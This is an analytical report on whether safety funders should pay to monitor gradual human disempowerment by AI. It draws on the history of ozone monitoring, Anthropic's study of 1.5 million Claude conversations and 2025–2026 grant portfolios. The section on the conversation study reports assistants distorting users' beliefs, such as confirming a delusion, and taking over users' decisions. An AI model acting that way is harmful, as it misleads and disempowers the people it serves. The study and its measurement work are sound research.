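British scientists began measuring ozone over Antarctica for the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research effort, and continued afterwards with no policy in view. Joseph Farman, who ran the measurements for the British Antarctic Survey, said in *Interview of Joseph Farman* (Norton, 1999) that closing stations that had taken so much effort to set up had seemed short-sighted. Concern about damage to ozone grew later, and from 1976 Farman concentrated on ozone as part of the Survey's response, according to its *Tributes to ozone hole expert*.

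Ozone over two British stations, Halley and Faraday, had been falling each spring since the mid-1970s, but scientists recognised this only in 1985, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole*. A staff shortage was part of the reason. Jon Shanklin, who joined the Survey in 1977, said in Norton's *Jon Shanklin* (1999) that there were too few people to process the ozone observations, and that he had about ten years' worth to check. Observers had confused local time with universal time, and typists had misread handwritten ones as sevens. A funder that paid for instruments but spent too little on analysis could expect a similar delay.

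Caution about false alarms may also have contributed. Farman had seen slight downward trends in the 1970s but put them down to noise, because the two stations' readings didn't match. In the southern summer of 1981–82, Shanklin took a new instrument to Halley and ran it beside the old one for two weeks. Their readings matched, so a faulty instrument was unlikely to explain the fall. Farman thought anyone who had reported a trend before the ozone hole had probably made a mistake.

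The British team published its finding in May 1985. A large research effort then linked the hole to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), according to EBSCO's *Researchers Discover a Hole in the Ozone Layer*. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol to phase out CFCs, according to Modern Building Services' *Scientist whose work led to phase out of CFCs dies*. *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, from Britain's public research funder UKRI, credits the finding with leading to a total ban on CFCs.

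That account is convenient for a research funder and probably gives the measurements too much credit. Governments had adopted the Vienna Convention, the framework for the Montreal Protocol, two months before the paper appeared, so they were already preparing a policy response. NASA satellites had also been measuring ozone since the late 1970s, and RealClimate (2017) warns that the familiar story of why NASA did not report the hole first may well be wrong. The satellites might have revealed the hole soon after the British ground stations did, in which case the stations added less to the chance of timely detection than their reputation suggests.

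However, the satellites started too late to show what ozone levels had been before the decline. The ground stations had almost two decades of earlier readings, which nobody could have recreated in 1985. This is the best support in either case for preserving a baseline. Yet a press article archived by News Sniffer says the Halley ozone project seemed especially vulnerable in the early 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher's government was squeezing science budgets.

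Governments could act quickly against CFCs because a limited set of products used them, such as refrigerators, air conditioners and industrial solvents, whereas fossil fuels powered almost everything. The warning about carbon came much earlier and was at least as clear, so the quality of the monitoring does not explain the slower response.

### What carries over to AI

For legislators, gradual disempowerment looks more like carbon dioxide emissions than ozone depletion, because businesses and governments use AI for many purposes and most of them expect to gain from it. A general index of human influence is therefore unlikely by itself to give governments a way to act. A narrower measurement, such as whether welfare officials can still decide claims without AI, might do so because a single ministry could respond to it, much as governments could protect the ozone layer by banning a single class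 of chemicals.

People who are losing influence may also be losing the power to respond, a difficulty that neither atmospheric series faced. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should pass a token tax, a tax on the use of AI, while they still depend on their citizens. If that argument is right, the chance of action falls as the evidence improves, and a government that waits for a clear trend may wait too long. The paper overstates its comparison with oil-rich states by saying that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but its point about timing does not depend on those examples.

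The case for preserving a baseline is stronger for AI than it was for carbon dioxide. Polar ice holds air from which past carbon dioxide levels can be measured, but there is no similar record of how judges, managers and civil servants made decisions before they had AI. Some of them already use it daily, and those who remember working without it will retire. A survey of current practice would become more valuable over time, even if nobody had a use for it this year.

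Monitoring could also direct research, as it did in both atmospheric cases. Scholars disagree about whether people would lose influence first through work, politics or culture. If a survey found that officials rarely overruled AI systems but company directors often did, researchers would have reason to study public offices first. Monitoring would have this benefit even if no legislature acted, although the benefit is much smaller than averting a catastrophe.

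Both atmospheric series showed what people had feared, so neither is an example of monitoring proving a fear wrong. They are famous partly for that reason, and a funder who judged monitoring by them alone would overestimate how often it discovers anything. Showing that a danger is not real can save money, but only as much as people would otherwise have spent on it. Suppose the field was going to spend $100m on gradual disempowerment, there was a 90% chance that the danger was not real, and, if it was not, monitoring had a 30% chance of showing this convincingly enough to redirect half of the money. Even if that half would otherwise have achieved nothing, the expected saving is $13.5m, less than the $20m cost of monitoring. The prospect of reassurance could justify a small study, though the study would have to be repeated as AI improved.

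### What 1.5 million conversations revealed

In January 2026 a team led by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic published *Who's in Charge?*, the study of situational disempowerment among chatbot users. Douglas and Duvenaud, who both helped write the paper on gradual disempowerment, supervised it. The team analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025.

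One AI model filtered out largely irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest, from "none" to "severe", for three dangers: that the assistant would distort the user's picture of reality, replace the user's moral judgment, or take over decisions and actions that should express the user's own values. For example, the team counted confirming a user's delusion about a government plot as severe. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

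Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases a day. The rate of moderate or severe cases was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

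The team mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. It did find signs of users adopting distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of users acting against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it. These figures are probably too low, because many people who regret following advice do not tell the chatbot.

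The team needed older conversations to look for a trend, but Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. Those from late 2024, which would have been the best baseline, were no longer available within about a year. The team instead used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over that period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

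The rise is hard to interpret. People discussed more personal subjects over time, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Another possibility is that as Claude made fewer simple errors, people had less reason to rate technical conversations, so personal ones made up a larger share of those rated. The team used the same rating method every month, so a change in method does not explain the trend, but it could not hold the population of users constant or follow individuals from one conversation to the next. The results cover only Claude, and other assistants may differ.

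The study provides little evidence about structural risk, as the team recognised. They chose situational disempowerment because it was "tractable to investigate", and noted that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much of it. For example, a company could replace all its staff with AI without a chatbot deceiving any of them. The team's choice also shows how monitoring can shift towards what is easy to measure.

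In terms of the formula, though, this kind of monitoring already has a user who can act on the results, because Anthropic can change how it trains Claude. It is less certain that a developer would do so. Conversations with more potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up from users than average, so a company that reduced that potential might please its customers less than a competitor would.

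A foundation could easily afford the researchers for such a study but could not buy the data. Anthropic held the conversations, and Sharma did all the analysis. The team published its rating instructions so that others could repeat the work, but they would still need a company to provide comparable samples, and that company could refuse or later withdraw. A regulator with the right powers could require the company to give access.

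Without those powers, a funder could pay volunteers to donate their conversations. If 2,000 people each donated 200 a year, researchers would have 400,000 conversations, and at the rate for Claude about 300 would carry a severe risk of distorting reality. Paying each person $60 a year would cost $120,000 annually. People willing to share their chats may not be typical, but researchers could follow them for years and ask what they did next, which the Anthropic study could not do.

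### A forecast built on assumed rates

A forecast of when disempowerment becomes irreversible would help a funder judge how soon a warning has to come. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, offers one. Sahoo argues that governments chase visible crises, neglect slow dangers, and delegate more decisions to AI because human deliberation seems slow. Officials then lose the skills they would need to challenge the AI, which encourages further delegation. The model published in March 2026 represents this loss of capacity as follows:

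next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated to AI − 0.09 if people leave their capacity unused)

Once capacity falls below a threshold, rebuilding it costs more than institutions will pay. Sahoo puts this point 15 to 20 years away in the main scenario, 40 to 50 years away if erosion is slower, and 8 to 12 if it is faster. Common safeguards, such as formal ways for people to contest AI decisions, only delay that point.

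The threshold at which the process becomes irreversible matters as much as the rates, but Sahoo does not give a number for it. An institution that delegated everything and never used its own skills would lose 17% of its capacity a year, leaving about 6% after 15 years and 2% after 20. If the threshold were a loss of half its capacity, the institution would reach it within four years.

Sahoo treats the existence of a point of no return as a robust finding because it appears in all three scenarios. But the scenarios vary only the speed of the decline, which the model assumes. Its equation has no term for training, recruitment or anything else that could restore capacity, so capacity can only fall or stay level, and steady erosion at any rate will eventually cross any threshold above zero.

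The evidence for the 8% and 9% rates is also weak. Sahoo takes them from research on outsourcing, privatisation and skill loss, much of which concerns individuals or factories rather than governments using AI. One paper cited for the loss of complex skills is titled "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory", which suggests a different subject and almost the opposite conclusion.

As a historical check, Sahoo calculates that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150bn in 2007 to $92bn in 2024, and from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending. If $150bn had been 86% of the total, the whole budget would have been about $174bn, but the government spent more than $2.7tn. The percentages may instead be shares of prevention and emergency spending combined. Either way, a fall in spending that began before governments used much AI cannot show how fast AI erodes their skills. Sahoo acknowledges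 that the rates are very uncertain and that evidence from one country is not enough.

The forecast gives a funder no reliable deadline, so it is more useful as a list of what to measure. Sahoo suggests tracking how often people challenge AI recommendations and how long policy experts stay in their jobs. Fewer challenges could mean that officials have lost their skills or that the AI has improved, so it would be better to test the skills directly.

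Such a test could quickly distinguish Sahoo's scenarios. Under complete delegation and disuse, capacity would fall in two years by about 10% at the low rates, 31% at the main rates and 51% at the high rates. If researchers gave 500 officials the same kind of case to decide without AI at the start and end of that period, sampling error would be about four percentage points each time. Real offices delegate less, so the scenarios would differ less, but two years of data could still rule out the high-rate scenario.

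### When to fund, refuse or run a pilot

The strongest case for immediate funding is for cheap baseline data that will soon be impossible to collect. Suppose a one-off survey of how officials and managers make decisions costs $1m and adds only two percentage points to the chance of detecting the harm in time. Using the other figures from the illustration, and again assuming no false alarms, the survey breaks even if there is a 5% chance that someone eventually acts. A funder that wants benefits worth five times its spending needs that chance to be 25%, half of what the $20m programme requires. The funder should also pay to store the answers and document the questions, since the Antarctic scientists lost some of the earliest readings from Halley when the station changed hands.

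A long and expensive programme needs a stronger justification. Its researchers should have secure access to the data and a way to distinguish a real change from a change in method or participants. They should also state in advance which results would count as a warning and which as reassurance. Two independent teams would be better than one, as suggested by the two Antarctic stations and the many years in which Keeling and NOAA both measured carbon dioxide.

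Often the funder will not know whether anyone would act on the results, and a pilot with a named user can help it find out. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a welfare ministry is serious about using the results. The chance of action is 60% if it is serious and 5% if it is not. The overall chance of action is then 27%, so the $20m programme would return 2.7 times its cost. A funder that requires a fivefold return should refuse to fund the programme.

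Suppose a $500,000 pilot would show whether the ministry is serious, and the funder would pay for the full programme only if it was. The expected cost is $8.5m and the expected benefit is $48m, a return of about 5.6 times. The same funder should therefore accept the pilot. If false alarms are as frequent and costly as in the earlier example, the return drops to about 3.1 times, so a pilot should also test how accurate the measurement is.

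The ministry could show it was serious by committing to a response before it saw any results. For example, it might agree that if more than a fifth of its officials failed to decide test cases correctly without AI, all its officials would work without it one day a month. Arms control offers a precedent for designing a measurement around a decision. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which was banned by a treaty. Inspectors needed to tell them apart, so experts built a device that distinguished them by measuring neutrons. The paper adds that no comparably reliable way to verify AI systems exists yet.

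A funder should refuse to pay for monitoring if no plausible result would change what a government, company or researcher does, or if existing statistics would reveal the trend just as soon. It should also refuse if the project depends on data that a company can withdraw when the results embarrass it.

The lack of a ready policy response is a weaker reason to refuse to fund monitoring when the same funder also turns down work on policy responses because nobody has shown that the harm is under way. A funder that applied both tests would never fund either. It could instead pay someone to draft a rule and find a ministry willing to use it. In the illustration, raising the chance of action from 10% to 20% would add $20m to the expected benefit of monitoring, as much as the whole programme costs.

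## 2025 to 2026: what safety funders changed in their portfolios

Safety funders' budgets grew quickly after "Gradual Disempowerment" appeared in January 2025. If the paper had persuaded them that work on structural AI risks was worth funding, some of the new money should have gone to that work. Checking this requires sorting grants by subject, which is difficult to do from funders' records.

### Counting structural grants

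Public databases leave out a lot of funding, and their totals change later. By November 2026, Coefficient Giving's database listed 75 grants worth $240.6m from its main AI fund that year. Manifund noticed that it omitted three grants the funder had announced: $160m for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, more than $70m for Redwood Research, and $10m for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety. Together, those three were worth about as much as all 75 listed grants. The 2025 total for another Coefficient Giving fund fell from $97m to $85m within two weeks, probably because staff re-dated or reclassified some grants.

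Some money appears in more than one set of accounts. Coefficient Giving gave $25.6m in 2025 to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants. Moskovitz's money also reaches the field through Lightcone Commons, a platform where funders who like the same project split its cost in proportion to their total giving in that round. A funder's share of a grant there is therefore a poor guide to how much the funder cares about the subject.

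One grant can also serve several purposes. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a $68m grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, for benchmarks, data and new programmes on the economics of AI. If a fifth of that went to economics, a count by main subject would miss $13.6m of structural funding, more than three times what the Future of Life Institute offered for its whole programme on power concentration in 2024.

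Funders have no agreed label for structural work either. A simple coding sorts each grant or call by how the funder describes it:

- it names gradual disempowerment;
- it names power concentration or post-AGI governance;
- it names neither.

Where a funder gives only "general support" as the purpose, the recipient's main subject has to serve instead.

The coding is crude because it depends on vocabulary. A survey of how officials use AI could fall under any of the three codes, depending on how it was described. Such counts probably miss some structural work, but they show how often funders set out to pay for it.

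### Coefficient Giving's expansion

Coefficient Giving committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351m in 2025. In September 2026 it said it was on track to commit more than $1bn that year. It committed $352m in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* puts its expected 2026 giving across all causes at $2bn, so AI safety could account for about half.

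In its September update, Coefficient Giving singled out four AI grants, for Resolution, Redwood Research, Epoch AI and the mathematicians' institute. They total at least $308m, and all fall under "neither", although Epoch's economics programmes may well produce findings on structural risk. A funder naturally picks its largest grants for such an update, so smaller structural ones could exist. The yearly totals don't show whether they do, because their three headings do not include governance, where most structural work would belong.

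Coefficient Giving cited two main reasons for spending faster. Its grantmakers had come to expect transformative AI sooner, perhaps within a few years, and they wanted organisations to be ready for a possible wave of new donations. The first reason affects which research on structural risk is useful to fund, though neither is about structural risk itself. A funder that expects transformative AI in three years has little use for a ten-year survey of delegation and more use for a cheap baseline collected this year, before offices hand over still more decisions to AI.

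A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving approved the mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. A grantmaker who wants to fund work on an unusual subject therefore no longer has to persuade many colleagues, though such work still needs a grantmaker to take it up.

### Two closures and a call for founders

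On 25 January 2026, Coefficient Giving stopped taking new applications to the governance call that Open Philanthropy had opened. It wrote that it wanted staff to spend more time "proactively identifying and addressing gaps". It expected its giving to AI governance to keep growing that year and thought it would probably open further calls. By this account, it closed the call to change how staff find grants, not because it doubted that governance work could succeed.

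The change could still make structural work harder to fund. An open call lets an economist propose something no grantmaker has thought of, while proactive grantmaking depends on the gaps its staff already see. EA Funds, which runs several effective altruism grantmaking funds, made this point when it launched a new AI fund in August 2026, arguing that starting from a funder's own view of what should exist works well for "ideas already on someone's radar".

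In February the former Open Philanthropy announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It had planned to spend $8m to $10m on AI tools for forecasting and sound reasoning, but now expected to support fewer projects. The notice gave no reason.

Coefficient Giving's forecasting call had come close to structural risk in one respect. In it, the funder warned that courts, universities and governments were quickly adopting AI for important decisions. It predicted that companies would fix gross errors themselves but might leave subtler ones that did not hurt sales, so it offered to pay for research on whether models support sound reasoning in their users. The call is coded as "neither" because it never mentioned disempowerment, but its closure removed one of the few ways to ask Coefficient Giving to fund research on how institutions reason with AI.

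On 9 September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, which invites people to found AI safety organisations. *About Project Tailwind* says that there are "critical, basic problems that no one owns", and compares what AI needs with aviation's accident investigators and finance's independent auditors. Gradual disempowerment is an unusually good example of a problem that no one owns. But the comparisons are all with industries where a particular product or company can fail, and gradual disempowerment may involve no single failure to investigate.

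According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a first grant can be $200,000 to $2m over 9 to 18 months, enough for the $500,000 monitoring pilot imagined earlier, and established teams can ask for $200m or more. The funder also tells founders that their goal, avoiding a catastrophe, is "nearly impossible to measure". It is therefore willing to fund work despite one of the main doubts people raise about structural risks, that nobody can observe whether the work succeeded.

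Other conditions are less favourable to work on structural risks. Software filters out proposals that do not relate directly to catastrophic risks from AI. A study of how welfare offices delegate decisions could fail this test of importance even if its plan were workable, unless the applicants explained the connection. The backgrounds that particularly interest the funder include machine learning, security-critical engineering, auditing and founding organisations. The list does not include history, economics or political science, which 80,000 Hours recommends for work on gradual disempowerment.

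Tailwind also publishes a list of initiatives it would like to fund. According to Coefficient Giving's *Build something important*, a grantmaker inside the organisation has endorsed each one. The list is far from complete, so an idea missing from it hasn't necessarily been rejected. Coefficient Giving expects the best founders to propose their own ideas.

### What the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for in 2025

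The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money for Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. It publishes each recipient and amount, so its grants are easier to classify. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33m in recommended grants. Nearly all are for general support, so classifying them by stated purpose alone would put the amount for gradual disempowerment at zero.

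Coding by recipient shows a little more funding for structural risks. The Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group (ACS), led by Jan Kulveit, was to receive $706,000, and Forethought, which studies AI-enabled coups among other things, $103,000. A generous count of the middle category would add five organisations that work on democracy, institutions, shared values or whistleblowing: the AI & Democracy Foundation, the Effective Institutions Project, the Meaning Alignment Institute, the Plurality Institute and OAISIS.

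| Code | Recipients | Amount | Share of round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | ACS | $0.71m | 2.1% |
| Power concentration or post-AGI governance, narrow count | Forethought | $0.10m | 0.3% |
| Power concentration or post-AGI governance, generous count | Forethought and the five others | $1.18m | 3.4% |
| Neither | Everyone else | $32.4m to $33.5m | 95% to 98% |

Structural work therefore received between $0.8m and $1.9m. Even the lower figure may be too high, because ACS also works on alignment and could spend its grant on that. Also, $306,000 of the ACS grant was a matching pledge, which Tallinn would pay only if other donors gave too. But the round also funded biosecurity, including $1.5m for SecureDNA, so structural work's share of the AI money was slightly higher than the table shows.

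The AI Futures Project alone was to receive $2.04m, more than all seven organisations in the generous count. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was to get $1.61m.

### Reading the Freedom Track

SFF expected its Freedom Track to distribute $2m to $4m in the 2026 round, but the track ended up with $31.22m, almost half the round's total.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) set up the Freedom Track and a parallel Fairness Track in 2024. *S-Process Tracks* (2026) defines a free society as one where people can pursue their goals without arbitrary interference from those in power, and says AI makes it much easier to exercise authority over others. Shapira, an evaluator on the round's Main Track, wrote in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026) that the Freedom Track was about avoiding concentrations of authority and protecting free speech, privacy,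 private property and self-governing territories, while the Fairness Track covered monopolistic practices and the unequal distribution of AI's benefits. Work on power concentration would therefore fit both tracks, and parts of their remit come close to gradual disempowerment.

Each track is a panel of evaluators, and its total is the money they recommend. All three panels consider every organisation that qualifies for a round, whatever its subject. Each evaluator estimates how much good successive amounts of money would do at each organisation. The funder decides how much weight each evaluator gets, and an algorithm turns these judgments into grants. If Tallinn particularly trusts a Freedom Track evaluator's opinion of alignment researchers, that evaluator will influence more of the money, and a grant to a mathematics institute will count towards the Freedom Track's total.

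This had already happened in 2025:

| Panel | Expected in 2025 | Recommended in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Recommended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | $6m–$12m | $14.97m | $10m–$20m | $13.49m |
| Freedom | $2m–$4m | $13.99m | $2m–$4m | $31.22m |
| Fairness | $2m–$4m | $1.80m | $2m–$4m | $8.02m |
| Simulated average of all evaluators | Not given | $3.58m | Not given | $10.40m |

(The estimate for the 2026 Main Track comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*.)

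In 2025 the evaluators on SFF's Freedom Track recommended $13.99m, while applications that targeted freedom alone received $1.11m from all panels. SFF observed that evaluators had crossed track boundaries so often that the distinctions had become "less meaningful". The Freedom evaluators' largest recommendations were $1.56m for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, $1.0m for a group that studies intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems, and $0.75m for a technology and security centre at RAND.

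*The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) is one evaluator's personal guide to organisations worth supporting. Its sections follow the usual divisions of the AI safety field, such as non-technical AI research, mathematics and decision theory. Mowshowitz also wrote that evaluators had too little time to investigate every promising application and relied heavily on rules of thumb. Evaluators short of time may favour groups they already know, and few of those groups do structural work.

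On the generous count, the Freedom evaluators gave about 9% of their money to structural organisations, compared with 5.5% for the full round. They supplied $689,000 of the ACS grant but only $6,000 for Forethought, the recipient that works most directly on how a small group might seize control. The small amount may reflect how much Forethought needed from SFF rather than a low opinion of its research.

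If the 2026 evaluators divided their money in the same way, about $2.8m of the $31.22m would have gone to structural work. This estimate is rough because the panels may have changed, but it is a better starting point than treating the full amount as money for freedom.

Most of the Freedom Track's increase came from the round growing when a second funder joined. Tallinn paid for the whole 2025 round. In 2026, Manifund puts his contribution at $34.10m and Moskovitz's at $29.03m. Tallinn gave almost exactly what he had given the year before, so Moskovitz's contribution accounts for the round's growth. If the Freedom Track had kept its 2025 share of 41%, the larger round alone would have raised its funding to about $25.7m. The other $5.5m came from its share rising to 49%.

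The published total does not fully reflect the evaluators' wishes either. The chief executive of the company that runs the process said the company had not taken forward some applications that evaluators recommended. The company also asked outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants, though it said they had no power to approve or reject them.

### New calls from smaller funders

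The clearest signs of interest in structural risk come from programmes with much less money. The four below each name or closely describe a structural subject, but none includes the term "gradual disempowerment" in its list of subjects.

| Programme | Structural subject | Money | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Power concentration; AI's gradual effects on human development and social behaviour | €50m over three to seven years, for all subjects | Power concentration |
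| Transformative AI Fund | Post-AGI governance | About $1m at launch, for all subjects | Post-AGI governance |
| Foresight Institute's Human Empowerment area | Which decisions people should keep and which they should delegate to AI | Usually less than the $30,000 to $100,000 typical of the wider call | Post-AGI governance, on a broad reading |
| Forethought's expression of interest | Extreme power concentration and AI-enabled coups | No total published | Power concentration |

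The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50m to the GTR fund in September 2026. Its six subjects are power concentration, gradual effects on human development, loss of control, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, and international agreements. If the fund divided its money equally among them, the first two would together receive between €2.4m and €5.6m a year, but it has not promised to do so. It prefers to fund people rather than predefined projects, so the split will depend on who applies. "Gradual effects on human development" could also mean the effect of chatbots on teenagers, which is closer to the situational disempowerment that Sharma's team measured at Anthropic.

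The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants since 2017. EA Funds includes post-AGI governance in the new fund's primary focus, alongside technical safety and other governance work. Grants will usually be below $150,000, which would suit Douglas's projects on indicators and past shifts in power. By 1 November the fund had not published any grants.

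Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, comes closest to addressing the mechanism of gradual disempowerment. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* argues that people should keep control where it improves results, where they have a right to it, or where giving it up would be irreversible, and that insisting on control in other cases may waste the benefits of AI. The RFP invites evidence on which cases belong in each group, and ways to detect "hollow oversight", such as when an official has 72 seconds to approve each refusal of a benefits claim.

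Foresight asks for interventions and measurements that can produce results within one to three years. But a $30,000 grant would pay for three months of a researcher's work at $10,000 a month. Foresight also strongly prefers applicants who will work in person at its centres, which disadvantages many academics who already have access to a ministry or a court.

The Future of Life Institute has moved the other way, at least for now. Its eight grants listed for 2025 total $7.08m. By November 2026 its only open programme was for people who make videos and other media about AI. That programme prioritises what the institute calls the industry's "race-to-replace", so it covers the loss of people's economic role, but it funds publicity rather than research. The institute had no open successor to its 2024 call on power concentration.

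### Did identifiable actors attract the money?

One advantage of working on power concentration is that the actors involved are identifiable. Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)* lists rules for the legitimate use of AI, audits and security measures to enforce those rules, and ways to spread authority over AI development among several parties. An AI company could write such rules into its terms of service, and a government could apply them to its own agencies.

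Until 1 February 2026, Forethought offered contracts, seed funding, introductions to funders and operational help to people looking for responses to the version of the problem with identifiable actors. It told applicants that they did not need a concrete idea. A member of its team had argued in 2025 that gradual disempowerment might be particularly hard to prevent, but Forethought has many researchers with different views, so one member's doubts do not explain what it chose to fund.

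A larger call, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, follows a similar pattern. Run with the Swiss non-profit Macroscopic Ventures, it offers about $10m, in grants of up to $2m, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. The subject is diffuse and political, and success would be hard to measure, but the relevant governments are identifiable, and some have leverage through the supply of chips or the location of data centres. The call falls under "neither" unless one counts American and Chinese dominance as power concentration. It shows that safety funders will put substantial money into institutional questions when they can see who might act on the answers.

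Risks from identifiable actors have attracted more calls for proposals, but the grant lists do not show that they have attracted more money. In SFF's 2025 round, the group behind the gradual disempowerment paper was to receive almost seven times as much as Forethought. Power concentration and post-AGI governance come out ahead only in the generous count, which includes organisations that work on democracy and institutions in general.

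Funders might also prefer to fund work on power concentration for reasons unrelated to tractability. A coup could happen within a few years and be impossible to reverse, so a funder with short timelines may regard it as more urgent. SFF gave a political reason for its two tracks. It thought evaluators who have to agree across party lines would undervalue freedom and fairness, because people associate each with one side, and that a separate panel for each value would avoid this. SFF did not claim that either track addressed an easier problem.

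Misalignment still attracts far more money than either kind of structural risk. Misalignment has no human culprit, but a few AI companies could act on the research. Funders may care more about whether someone specific can use the results than about whether anyone is to blame.

### Did the 2025 paper change anything?

Much of the support for neighbouring subjects came before the paper. In 2024, SFF created its Freedom and Fairness Tracks and the Future of Life Institute offered $4m for work on power concentration. Of the later programmes, only the GTR fund looks likely to exceed $4m. If a third of its money went to its two structural subjects, they would receive about €16.7m over the fund's life.

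The funders did not mention "Gradual Disempowerment" when they explained their changes. Coefficient Giving cited shorter timelines and expected donations, and EA Funds cited a shortage of new organisations. EA Funds also said that recent developments and debates on the EA Forum, which included discussion of the paper, had informed its choice of subjects beyond catastrophic risk, such as the welfare of digital minds. But it treats post-AGI governance as part of its work on catastrophic risk. This omission is weak evidence that the paper had no influence, since grantmakers can be persuaded by a paper without crediting it.

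The ACS grant is the best candidate for a direct effect, because SFF recommended it in the year the paper appeared, to the group led by the paper's first author. But the list would look the same if the grant were for the group's alignment research. The grant is also tiny compared with the field's growth. Coefficient Giving's spending on technical safety, security and field-building rose by $183m between 2024 and 2025, about 260 times the ACS grant.

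Growth on that scale makes the paper's influence harder to detect. If every subject had grown in step with Coefficient Giving's budget, funding for structural work would have doubled in 2025 even if no funder had changed its mind. Evidence of a real change would be a rise in structural work's share of spending, or a funder that took up the subject and gave the paper's argument as its reason, but the public record so far contains neither.

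It may be too soon to expect such grants. A researcher who read the paper in early 2025 needed time to develop a project, apply and wait for a decision. SFF's 2026 round, which closed to applications in April, was its first to give these applicants more than a year to develop a project and apply. EA Funds has promised a breakdown of the Transformative AI Fund's grants by subject before the end of 2026. If post-AGI governance is missing from it, the number of applications on the subject would show whether the fund rejected such work or nobody proposed it.

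## 2025 to 2026: other explanations for the low funding

A funder with no doubts about tractability could still have spent little on structural risk. It might have lacked the staff to look into the subject, found nobody to run a project, or given priority to more urgent dangers. Because one organisation supplied most of the money, its judgement could also have kept funding low across the whole field. Funding may also have been higher than it appeared, if other foundations were paying for the same work under other names.

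### Too few grantmakers and founders

In December 2025 Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that perhaps most of the activities that would improve the outcome of transformative AI had no significant project behind them. He thought the main reason was that funders received no promising applications for most of them. Coefficient Giving therefore wanted to do more "active grantmaking", in which its staff design a project, look for a founder and persuade that person to take the money.

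That takes a lot of staff time, and staff were scarce too. While recruiting in May 2026, Coefficient Giving said that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30m in the first year, and that without the hire this money would usually go unspent for another year. A grantmaker who had recently left Coefficient Giving's governance team guessed that the equivalent of only 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants. The same person had regularly seen plausibly good proposals fail, or wait too long, because nobody had time to assess them.

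An occasional evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) found this hard to believe. SFF hires people for a month or two, and they direct millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and short of money. The evaluator named five AI safety organisations that could use another $10m. Coefficient Giving replied that such groups might be looking for other donors, might fall below its bar for further funding, or might be in a queue its staff had not reached. It added that active grantmaking takes far more time than answering applications. If so, the staff shortage most harms projects that do not exist yet, which include much of the possible work on structural risk.

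Busy grantmakers also have a reason to prefer large grants, even when they expect a small one to succeed. Suppose that checking a $10m renewal takes four weeks, and that the grant would do 1.2 times as much good as the funding bar requires. The gain over the bar is worth $2m, or $500,000 for each week of work. A $150,000 study of how officials delegate decisions takes two weeks to check, because the grantmaker does not know the field. To be an equally good use of time, the study must yield a gain of $1m over the bar, so it has to do almost eight times as much good per dollar as the bar requires.

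Anthropic ran into this limit with its own economics grants. Its first programme offered awards of $10,000 to $50,000 for research on AI's economic effects. A year later, the company concluded that it could not easily manage many small grants at once. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) set a minimum of $1m for direct grants.

The same calculation applies to small alignment projects, but they have more places to apply for funding. By November 2026, BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15m for work on AI safety and biosecurity, according to Manifund. An economist studying the tax base could also apply to BlueDot, but would have to explain why the subject counted as AI safety.

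The evidence that applicants were scarce is weaker. More than 300 teams applied for Britain's 20 systemic safety grants. In 2026 a new funding round run by grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed at Manifund, drew 581 applications for $1m. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and the money paid for 33 projects. Many people therefore wanted small grants for AI safety and could persuade a reviewer that they deserved one. This is compatible with Muehlhauser's complaint, since someone who can run a $30,000 project may be unable or unwilling to found an organisation. The shortage of founders is not peculiar to AI. Coefficient Giving has asked whether global health has enough fundable plans, and enough leaders to carry them out, for the money that may soon arrive.

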